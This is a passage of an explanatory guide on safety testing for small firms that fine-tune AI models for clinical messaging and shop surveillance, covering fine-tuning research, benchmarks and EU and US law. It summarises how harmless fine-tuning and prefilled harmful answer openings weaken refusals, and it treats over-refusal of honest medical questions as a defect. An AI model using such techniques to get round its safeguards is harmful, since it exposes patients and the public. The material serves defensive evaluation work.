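# Safety testing for small organisations that fine-tune AI models for medical and surveillance use

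## Who small deployers are and what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Large language models are programs that generate text piece by piece. Their developers spend weeks or months training a general model, and many publish its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can download such an open model and adapt it. Some of those who do are small deployers, such as clinics, startups and integrators that put an AI system into use without a dedicated safety or evaluation team. The original developer has usually given the model safety training, but fine-tuning can weaken its effect. For a small deployer, safety testing means finding out with a few people and a modest budget whether the adapted system will harm patients or people under surveillance.

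A small deployer might be a group of clinics with twelve clinicians and one engineer. Patients send messages through an online portal, and answering them takes up part of the clinicians' day. The engineer downloads an open model with 8 billion weights, fine-tunes it on the clinics' past messages and replies, and sets it up to draft a reply to every new message for a clinician to edit and send. Another small deployer might be an integrator that takes a model that handles both images and text and fine-tunes it on labelled camera clips to flag possible thefts and fights in a shop. If the model flags someone wrongly, a guard may stop an honest customer.

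Both cases are invented, but researchers have published work close to them. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion weights on 144,000 exchanges from an American hospital's patient portal. They chose that size partly because hospitals often prefer to run models on their own machines to keep patient messages private. One graphics card was enough, but they had the support of a university computer science department and a panel of 13 clinicians, and the hospital did not use the models with real patients. The clinic group has only one engineer and plans to use its model with real patients.

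*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes fine-tuning an open model as the main route to AI for practitioners with limited expertise, computing power and data. An alternative is to use existing models without further training. In *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models*, Yagersew (2026) describes a theft detector that works this way. Cheap object-detection software runs continuously, and a general vision model, guided by written instructions, examines only the suspicious moments. Yagersew puts the cost at $50–100 a month per shop, compared with $200–500 for commercial systems. This approach leaves the starting model's weights unchanged, but the finished system still needs testing.

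### How a general model acquires its safety behaviour

Most developers of open models publish only the finished weights, but the Allen Institute for AI published the full training process for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text over up to 5.9 trillion fragments. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, including a recipe for poison. In instruction training, developers then show it requests paired with good answers. In preference training, they use a better and a worse answer to the same request and adjust the weights to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, software scores them, and the weights shift to make high-scoring answers more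 likely.

Models learn refusal, which means declining to carry out harmful requests, from the examples in these later stages. In Ettinger and colleagues' safety tests, where higher scores are safer, the 7-billion-weight chat version of Olmo 3 scored 89.5 after instruction training, 89.9 after preference training and 87.6 after reinforcement learning. These scores suggest that refusal can develop early, since nearly all of the measured safety was in place after instruction training. A small deployer later runs technically the same procedure with its own examples, and the model has no separate safety part that the engineer could leave untouched. The choice of starting model also matters. On the same tests, Qwen 3 8B, a popular open model, scored 78.4 and Apertus 8B scored 71.1, before any small deployer had fine-tuned them.

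Training a model to refuse requests has side effects. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of preference pairs in which the better answer was a refusal written by a person. The model began to refuse too much and lost earlier skills, so the team switched to refusals the model had generated itself. In the evaluations in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the instruction training that made models harder to misuse also made them refuse more harmless requests. That is a serious defect in a clinic, where a parent may need to ask about an overdose because a child has just swallowed tablets.

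OpenAI has since moved away from training models to either refuse or comply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, so training depends more on what the answer contains than on how the request looks. Fine-tuning a model trained this way might damage its ability to give careful partial answers as well as its tendency to refuse, and a test that only counts refusals would miss some of that damage.

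### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind, needs pairs of an input *x* (a patient's message) and a desired output *y* (the reply that a clinician sent). The training software adjusts the weights *θ* to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = − average of log π_θ(y | x)

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the reply *y* after the message *x*. The software repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the clinicians' actual replies become likely outputs. Nothing in the formula concerns harmful requests. The clinics' archive probably contains very few refusals, and if it contains none, nothing in the training preserves the model's earlier tendency to refuse.

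Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 harmless examples and measured at each layer how strongly it favoured words that open a refusal and words that open a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the preference for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the preference for compliance now grew earlier and became stronger. The change was mostly near the output. In the last layer, the sensitivity of refusals to small changes in the weights rose 11.2-fold, while the same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold in a comparison model. On this account, the model still represents a request as harmful, but fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns this into a refusal.

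Researchers haven't settled why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* emphasises curvature, which can bend the path of training towards safety-sensitive weights even when the first steps point elsewhere. Whatever the cause, an engineer can't infer from harmless training data, or from good performance on the clinics' own task, that the model still refuses harmful requests. How much safety is lost in practice has to be measured in the training experiments.

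Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Small deployers mostly use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on:

W_new = W_old + BA

*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) defines W_old as a table of numbers with *d* rows and *d* columns, B as a table with *d* rows and *r* columns, and A as a table with *r* rows and *d* columns, where the rank *r* is far smaller than *d*. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, the full table has about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The original table stays intact, so the engineer can detach the add-on to recover the starting model exactly. Running the same safety tests on the starting and fine-tuned models then takes little effort, but it is easy to forget.

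LoRA needs much less hardware than full fine-tuning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model takes more than 560 GB of graphics memory, while LoRA takes 145 GB. In proportion, a model with 8 billion weights would need about 64 GB for full fine-tuning or 17 GB for LoRA, and long training texts add to both. Seegmiller and colleagues used LoRA with rank 8 and a single 48 GB card. For the shop cameras, Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, trained rank-8 add-ons for vision models of 2 to 4 billion weights on 1,610 clips. Each model took about 40 hours to train on a server with two 40 GB data-centre cards. The models were tested on two 16 GB consumer cards, so an integrator could rent the larger server for a weekend to train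 a model, then install it on a machine with the smaller cards.

LoRA also tends to keep a model's output closer to that of the starting model than full fine-tuning does, though it is more sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step), according to the research that *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews. Even so, in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA training on the use of software tools left one small model with about 80% of its earlier score on general-knowledge questions and another with only 61%. A small add-on can also hold a lot of private text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) estimates that a rank-16 add-on for a 7-billion-weight model has room for about 10 megabytes, enough for thousands of patient messages. That figure is a capacity, not a measured leak, but in the same experiments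 supervised fine-tuning stored most of the content of secrets that the researchers had planted in the training data.

### Benchmarks, judge models and guardrail models

A safety benchmark is a fixed list of test requests with a rule for scoring the answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories. The result is usually an unsafe response rate, the share of requests to which the model gives a harmful answer.

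Reading hundreds of answers after every training run is tedious, so researchers use a judge model, an AI model that labels another model's answers. The SORRY-Bench judge is a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on 2,640 hand-labelled answers. Its agreement with human labels was 81% on a measure that corrects for chance. A small team can build a judge too. Seegmiller and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to decide whether a draft already contained a given sentence from a clinician's reply. The model was right 17% of the time before fine-tuning and 96% of the time after fine-tuning on 450 labelled examples, but the test had only 50 examples and covered only that narrow task.

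A guardrail model screens each request or answer during use and blocks those it classes as unsafe. It is separate from the main model, so fine-tuning the main model does not change it. The same software can also serve as a judge: *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's guardrail model Llama Guard 3 this way. Qwen3Guard's developers deliberately graded their safety training with two other models because they feared that using their own guardrail model would reward answers that merely suited it (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). A clinic that filters its drafts with one guardrail model should likewise score them with something else.

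### Three failures that tests often mix

A model may comply with a malicious request, such as one asking how to poison a relative without detection. The right response is to refuse, and most safety benchmarks test for this. The danger is limited in the clinics' set-up because a clinician sees the draft first, but it would grow if the clinics let replies go out unread.

A model may also give a harmful answer to an honest question. For example, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin might ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the model might draft a reply saying yes. Refusing to answer would not help, because the patient needs a correct answer.

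A model may also act outside its intended purpose, which is the use its maker declares for it. The clinics declared their system a drafting aid, so if its drafts start to propose diagnoses, it is doing work nobody has checked it for, even if the diagnoses are right. The same is true of theft-detection cameras that a shop owner uses to time staff breaks. *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)* (Chauhan, 2026), a family physician's advice to independent practices, recommends comparing a product's officially cleared uses with its marketing word for word, and warns that the two very often differ. The legal consequences depend on who counts as the maker.

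Benchmarks do not separate requests along these lines. One of SORRY-Bench's four broad domains is "potentially unqualified advice", which includes medical advice, and the benchmark counts a refusal there as the safe result. A model that has learned to draft clinicians' replies will probably score worse on such requests, and the lower score may only show that the product works. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to clinical use with MedHarm, a benchmark of 1,100 medical queries in ten equal categories. These include covert poisoning and targeted harm, but also drug interactions, where the person asking may well be a worried patient. Besides refusal, MedHarm's judge model rates whether an answer contains usable harmful detail and whether it points to a safe alternative. Still, a single average over all ten categories mixes malicious requests with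 honest ones. Sorting requests by intent is also uncertain. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o label prompts as innocuous, dual-use or harmful, and their own reading of 100 prompts matched its labels in 78% of cases.

The same training run can also make some failures more common and others less common. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how often certain elements appear in replies from clinicians, the starting models and the fine-tuned models.

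| Element of the reply | Clinicians | Starting models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% |
| Medical planning (tests, treatment) | 19% | 82% | 26% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% |
| Backup plan if things get worse | 22% | 18% | 2% |

Fine-tuning made the models less likely to offer assessments and treatment, as a clinic that wants only a drafting aid would hope. It also nearly eliminated advice on what to do if symptoms worsen, and leaving that out can hurt a patient who asked an honest question. The models probably learned to omit this advice from the replies busy clinicians send. In a sample of replies sent through the portal, only 3% contained a backup plan. The 22% average comes mostly from replies that clinicians wrote for the study, with time to spare and a prompt for each element. An automatic classifier produced these percentages,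 and it was mediocre at spotting both assessments and backup plans, so small differences mean little. Classifier error is unlikely to explain the large differences, which no benchmark of malicious requests would have revealed.

### What a small deployer lacks and what it has

Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning has made their model less safe. Those who do know will struggle to find suitable tests. Because MedHarm's queries are dangerous, Li and colleagues plan to give the data to qualified researchers on request, and a clinic's engineer may not qualify. Yagersew tested the theft detector's vision model on 169 clips, all staged in a controlled setting. The starting model's developer ran its own safety tests, but these do not normally come with the downloaded weights. Olmo 3 is an exception because its data and evaluation code are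 published.

Small deployers also lack statistical help. Chauhan, who has also been an operating executive at a telehealth company, points out that an independent practice has no informatics committee or data engineers but carries the same legal and clinical exposure as a large hospital system. Chauhan gives the example of a risk model from a hospital where 20% of patients deteriorate. In a practice where 4% do, the model may still rank patients correctly, but its probabilities will be wrong and staff will get too many false alarms. A statistician would ask about the difference in rates before the practice bought the model.

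The clinics do, however, employ the people best able to recognise a dangerous draft. Seegmiller and colleagues paid clinicians $50 to write ten full replies, which took about an hour. At that rate, 300 replies would cost $1,500 and take 30 hours, which twelve clinicians could split between them. The clinics shouldn't expect a single correct answer, though, because using one clinician's reply as the draft for another's saved only about 24% of the editing in that study. Asking clinicians whether a draft could hurt someone is probably a better use of their time than asking whether they would have written it.

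The clinics also have real messages from their own patients, which no public benchmark can offer, and can test on them if the engineer sets some aside before training. Seegmiller and colleagues held back 2,000 of their 146,000 conversations. Unlike the developer of a general model, who has to prepare for every kind of user, the clinics know who writes to them and about what, and can list the mistakes they fear most. The integrator's task looks even narrower than the clinics', with fixed cameras and a handful of events to flag, but the system may keep changing after installation. The shoplifting detector in *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (Yao, Rashvand and colleagues, 2026) goes on adapting to a shop's own unlabelled footage, so the model in use after six months is not quite the one that was tested.

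## What the law asks of a small firm that modifies a model

Product-safety law puts most of the duty to test on a product's maker and much less on its user. Fine-tuning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the clinics' engineer and the shop integrator both change a model that someone else made. Whether the law treats them as makers depends partly on how much they change the model, but more often on the purpose they state for it.

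### Users and makers under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for one's own use. So an EU clinic group that builds a drafting system from downloaded weights is probably both a provider and a deployer, even if it never sells it.

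Most systems carry few duties under the Act. The heavy duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. The second is through Annex I, which lists product-safety laws, including the one on medical devices. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body.

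A firm that buys a finished system can also become its provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying a high-risk system, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third can happen without any retraining. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour, so a shop owner who starts using theft-detection cameras to time staff breaks could take on a provider's duties.

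A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Suppose an integrator fine-tunes a certified face-recognition system on a shop's footage. If accuracy falls enough to affect compliance, the integrator becomes the provider. It can only find this out by running the same tests before and after fine-tuning. The Commission was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the think tank CERRE.

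When a new provider takes over, the original provider must cooperate by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving technical access for testing, which a small firm lacks. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the engineer should check for such a clause before starting. Suppliers of components must also agree in writing what help they will give. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Even then, a clinic that downloads weights from a website will have trouble getting a large developer to sign an agreement.

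Providers of high-risk systems must test them before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. The test data must be relevant to the people and setting involved and sufficiently representative of them. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, and the technical file must contain dated and signed test reports. The Act doesn't set a number of test cases or a minimum accuracy, so the provider has to choose both and justify the choice. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs, but they don't have to run these tests.

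### The one-third threshold

Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind that small deployers usually start from. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's provider has to document how it trained and tested the model, among other things. Under guidelines issued in July 2025, which the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, a firm that fine-tunes such a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

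A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and suppose the clinics fine-tune it on 75,000 pairs of messages and replies, at about 300 tokens a pair:

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
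- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³
- Fine-tuning on 22.5 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (22.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸

The clinics' fine-tuning uses less than 1/200,000 of the compute needed to reach the threshold. LoRA reduces their compute slightly further because it skips some of the calculation for the frozen weights. The clinics would have to train on five trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Some developers don't publish their training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier who can't find or estimate the figure uses a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk. The lower figure is about 30,000 times what the clinics use. Training for the shop cameras is also well below that figure. Two 40 GB data-centre cards of a common type, running at full rated speed for the 40 hours that Borodin and colleagues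 needed, would perform at most about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A small deployer need not worry about this compute threshold, but it may still be the provider of a high-risk system. Fine-tuning with little compute can also have a large effect on safety, as Guo and colleagues showed with 100 harmless examples.

### New dates and reliefs for small firms

The high-risk duties have not started yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Duties for the uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

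Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives a private clinic a reason to leave an old model unchanged, which may not be good for patients. It's unclear whether retraining on newer messages would count as a significant design change.

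Under the Omnibus, small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and outside assessors must accept it. They can also scale their quality management to their size, and those without partner or linked companies can meet some of the quality management requirements in a simplified way. Several of these provisions also apply to companies with up to about 750 employees.

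Another change lets providers and deployers use sensitive personal data, such as health records or ethnicity, to look for bias that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The clinics could use such data to check whether their model drafts worse replies for some groups of patients.

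Small providers still have to meet the same standard of evidence, with the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires. ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, cites Commission estimates that compliance costs hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk product, and doubts that there will be enough approved assessors by December 2027. National regulatory sandboxes, due by 2 August 2027, may help some firms.

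### When software becomes a medical device

In the UK, the EU and the US, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose. Under British and EU law, the maker's labels, instructions and promotional material establish that purpose. If these present the software as a way to diagnose, monitor, treat or prevent disease, it is a medical device, whichever model it uses. One sentence on a startup's website can be enough, and a disclaimer elsewhere on the site is unlikely to change that.

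The clinics can reasonably argue that their system isn't a medical device if it only writes up what a clinician has already decided. That argument is much weaker if the system's drafts suggest treatment. EU rules normally place software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. An independent assessor must then examine it, and that requirement makes it high-risk under the AI Act. British rules have been more lenient and have left much of this software in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products.

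Makers in both places need a clinical evaluation. For software, this means showing that the output relates to the patient's condition, that the software computes the output reliably, and that it works for the intended patients. A safety benchmark covers very little of this. England's National Health Service also has two clinical safety standards, one for makers and one for organisations that put a system into use. Both require a log of possible hazards and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. A few clinicians and an engineer could draft these documents over several afternoons.

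EU law partially exempts health institutions that make devices for their own patients. They must still meet the general safety requirements, document how they do so, and explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. A startup that sells the same software to clinics can't use the exemption.

American law also starts from intended use, but Congress has excluded some kinds of software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains one exclusion in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026. Decision support software escapes device law if it meets four criteria:

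1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The clinics' system could fall on either side, depending on what they let it do.

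| Function | Probable US status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies about appointments and bills | Not a device | Congress excluded administrative support |
| Lists treatment options for a clinician and shows the guideline behind them | Not a device | It can meet all four criteria |
| Suggests treatment without showing any basis | Device | The clinician can't review the reasoning |
| Assesses a patient's phone photo of a rash | Device | It analyses an image for a medical purpose |
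| Raises an alarm when a message suggests a stroke | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Sends treatment advice straight to patients | Device | It advises patients, not professionals |

The fourth criterion is hard for a fine-tuned language model to meet. The FDA's examples of software outside device law include a program that checks a prescription against current drug labelling and warns the clinician about an interaction. A fine-tuned model might give the same warning about warfarin and ibuprofen, but it generates the warning from its weights, so the clinician has no source to check unless the engineer adds one. The guidance also recommends telling clinicians what data the developer relied on, the results of validation studies, and for which patients performance is untested or varies widely. A firm therefore needs a good deal of test evidence even to stay outside device law. The guidance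 is not binding, though, and a firm can meet the criterion in another way.

If the software is a device and needs FDA authorisation, the maker has to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. That process is poorly suited to a model that the maker retrains every few months. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets makers include a plan for future changes in their application. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and validate them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Other modifications can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

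Such a plan doesn't cover a clinic that fine-tunes another company's authorised device. Under US rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a remanufacturer and has a manufacturer's duties. Licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for their own practice are exempt from registering with the FDA, so a physician-run clinic may face fewer requirements than a startup selling the same product.

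The agency may write separate rules for generative models. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on them, which drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says that risk under the paper's approach depends on how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The clinics would rate higher on independence if they let replies go out without anyone reading them first.

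### American rules on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most practices that treat Medicare or Medicaid patients. A 2024 federal rule applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. Since 1 May 2025, the rule has required practices to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, but left the wider duty on care tools in place.

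The rule does not specify a test or an acceptable error rate. In explaining the rule, the health department wrote that, to judge whether a practice's efforts were reasonable, it would consider the practice's size and resources and whether it had customised the tool. Fine-tuning is customisation, so the clinics could find it hard to blame the original developer. A sensible record would list the inputs and compare the quality of drafts between groups of patients. Patient messages can reveal age, sex or disability even after the engineer removes those fields from the data.

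Colorado's AI law of 2024 covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions, including decisions about health care. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and complete yearly impact assessments, which had to include the measures used to evaluate the system and its known limitations. Firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt, but only if they did not train the system on their own data. A small clinic could therefore qualify if it bought a finished product, but not if it fine-tuned a model on its own messages.

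In 2025 Colorado legislators delayed the start of the law from February to 30 June 2026, with its content still in dispute. The 2024 wording may no longer match a firm's present duties, so a clinic in the state should check the current statute before relying on any exemption.

### Limits on biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned its real-time use for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for abduction victims or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. The ban also covers companies acting on behalf of the police. Separately, the Act bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

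The police ban doesn't normally cover a shop that checks customers against its own watchlist. But the shop's system is high-risk under Annex III, so the provider will have to test it for accuracy and for bias between groups. If the provider hasn't fully applied recognised technical standards, an outside assessor must also examine the system. In most cases, two competent people will have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, which is difficult in a shop with one guard. EU data protection law already forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

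Integrators should be careful how they describe a camera that only flags a hand moving towards a pocket, even though it doesn't identify anyone. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring people's intentions from biometric data, and Annex III lists emotion recognition as high-risk. A product described as detecting "intent to steal" from the way someone moves might fall within that definition, while one that reports a concealed item probably would not.

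The US has no general federal law on biometric privacy, but some states do. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. They must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law doesn't require accuracy tests, so a shop could comply fully and still accuse the wrong customer. However, federal regulators have used general consumer law against careless use of face recognition.

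## Training experiments on how fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour

To measure how fine-tuning affects safety, researchers give a model a set of harmful requests, fine-tune a copy of it, and give the copy the same requests. The two models differ only in the extra training, so if the rate of unsafe responses rises by more than chance would explain, the training caused the increase. Comparing two released models gives weaker evidence, because they usually differ in many ways at once. If the fine-tuned model will now explain how to break into a house, it has lost some of its safety training. But the experiments don't involve patients, so a clinic can't use them to estimate how many patients the model's drafts would hurt.

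### Harmless data and lost refusals

In an early and influential experiment, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the unsafe response rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%, and that of Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly weakened safety somewhat less. The team also connected Llama-2 to an image encoder and trained it on harmless conversations about pictures, which raised its unsafe response rate from 0% to 18.8%. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened safety further, so an engineer can make a model less safe through poor settings as well as through the data.

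Fraser and colleagues then tested how repeatable such results are. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Dolly and on a random subset of Alpaca, with 14,624 pairs in each. Neither dataset included safety-related questions, so the models saw no new examples of refusal. The team used LoRA for five epochs (passes through the data) and saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, after each one. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Together with further runs that used the models' own answers as training data, this produced 150 checkpoints, which the team tested on SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests.

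The unsafe response rate rose substantially for both models on both datasets, then stayed high or kept rising with more epochs. In some other studies, safety has recovered in later epochs. The size of the increase varied with the random seed, even with identical data and settings. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model's unsafe response rate ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, or about 321 to 361 of the 440 requests fulfilled. A team that trains only once gets a single result from that range and could easily mistake a low rate caused by the seed for evidence of a safer method.

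The same fine-tuned model got different scores when the researchers tested it five times, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one model responded with a rebuke on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

A model can also fulfil a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. Fraser and colleagues scored the answers to hate-speech requests with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. One request asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. The Mistral model's list of insults scored 0.90, while the Llama model's vague remark about the economy scored 0.04. SORRY-Bench's judge model counted both answers as fulfilling the request, so the unsafe response rate can overstate the danger from a weak model.

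Fraser and colleagues call both starting models instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the versions without "Instruct" in the name, which developers normally publish before any instruction or safety training. If the study used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

The increase also didn't extend to GPT-4o-mini, a closed model that the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's service for $17 to $38 a run. It became less harmful, probably because OpenAI had added safety measures to the service. A small deployer that uses a hosted service may get similar protection, but it can't tell how that protection works or whether it will last. Testing a hosted model can also cause problems with the provider. OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because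 of the benchmark's questions.

Guo and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they started with models that clearly had safety training. They fine-tuned two of them on harmless Alpaca examples and measured how often each gave unsafe responses to 330 harmful instructions.

| Starting model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
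| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Training all the weights on 100 examples also cut Llama's score on a broad knowledge exam from 69% to 55%, so those settings were probably harsh. LoRA is closer to what a small deployer would do. With 100 examples, LoRA did no measurable harm to safety, but with 5,000 it left Llama giving unsafe answers almost half the time, about five times as often as Qwen. Llama's exam score fell by only three points in that case, too little for an engineer to notice the loss of safety from the score. The clinics' 75,000 pairs are far more than the largest training set in this experiment.

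Fine-tuning on medical data can also weaken safety behaviour. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 62–67% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless medical exam questions. It refused 61–66% after fine-tuning on general instructions, so medical data seems about as risky as general instructions.

### Why harmless data weakens refusal

In a further test, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The questions and the training method stayed the same, but the unsafe response rate ended up only slightly above its starting level. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers, the model was even a little safer than before. Most of the damage therefore seems to depend on how new the answers are to the model, since fine-tuning alone is not enough to explain it.

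One possible reason, based on the training formula, is that a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them barely changes the weights. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians' replies are quite different from a starting model's, so training on them changes the weights more. However, Fraser and colleagues tested only one very small model, and their test doesn't show which weight changes weaken safety behaviour.

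#### The first words of an answer

One proposed explanation is that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its replies to harmful instructions. The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 69% of the time. When the researchers forced its replies to start with phrases like these, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Models learn in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal usually goes on to refuse, so safety training can appear to work while changing little beyond the opening.

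Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first part of a harmful answer, safety-trained models went from almost never producing harmful content to doing so more than half the time. Later work fits this account. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that refusals typically begin within the first 20 tokens of an answer. Guo and colleagues tested two Llama models that had lost the effect of extra safety training after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase cut the unsafe response rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other.

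The greeting at the top of each of the clinics' archived replies would therefore matter, because refusals also start in a reply's first words. A model that learns to open every draft with "Thanks for your message" has been trained away from opening with "I cannot". This is an inference, because Qi and colleagues tracked the changes word by word while fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and their evidence on harmless data is less direct.

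#### Overlap in the weights

Another explanation is that some harmless examples may happen to shift the model's weights in the same direction as harmful ones. If this were the main cause, an engineer could keep the model safe by leaving those examples out.

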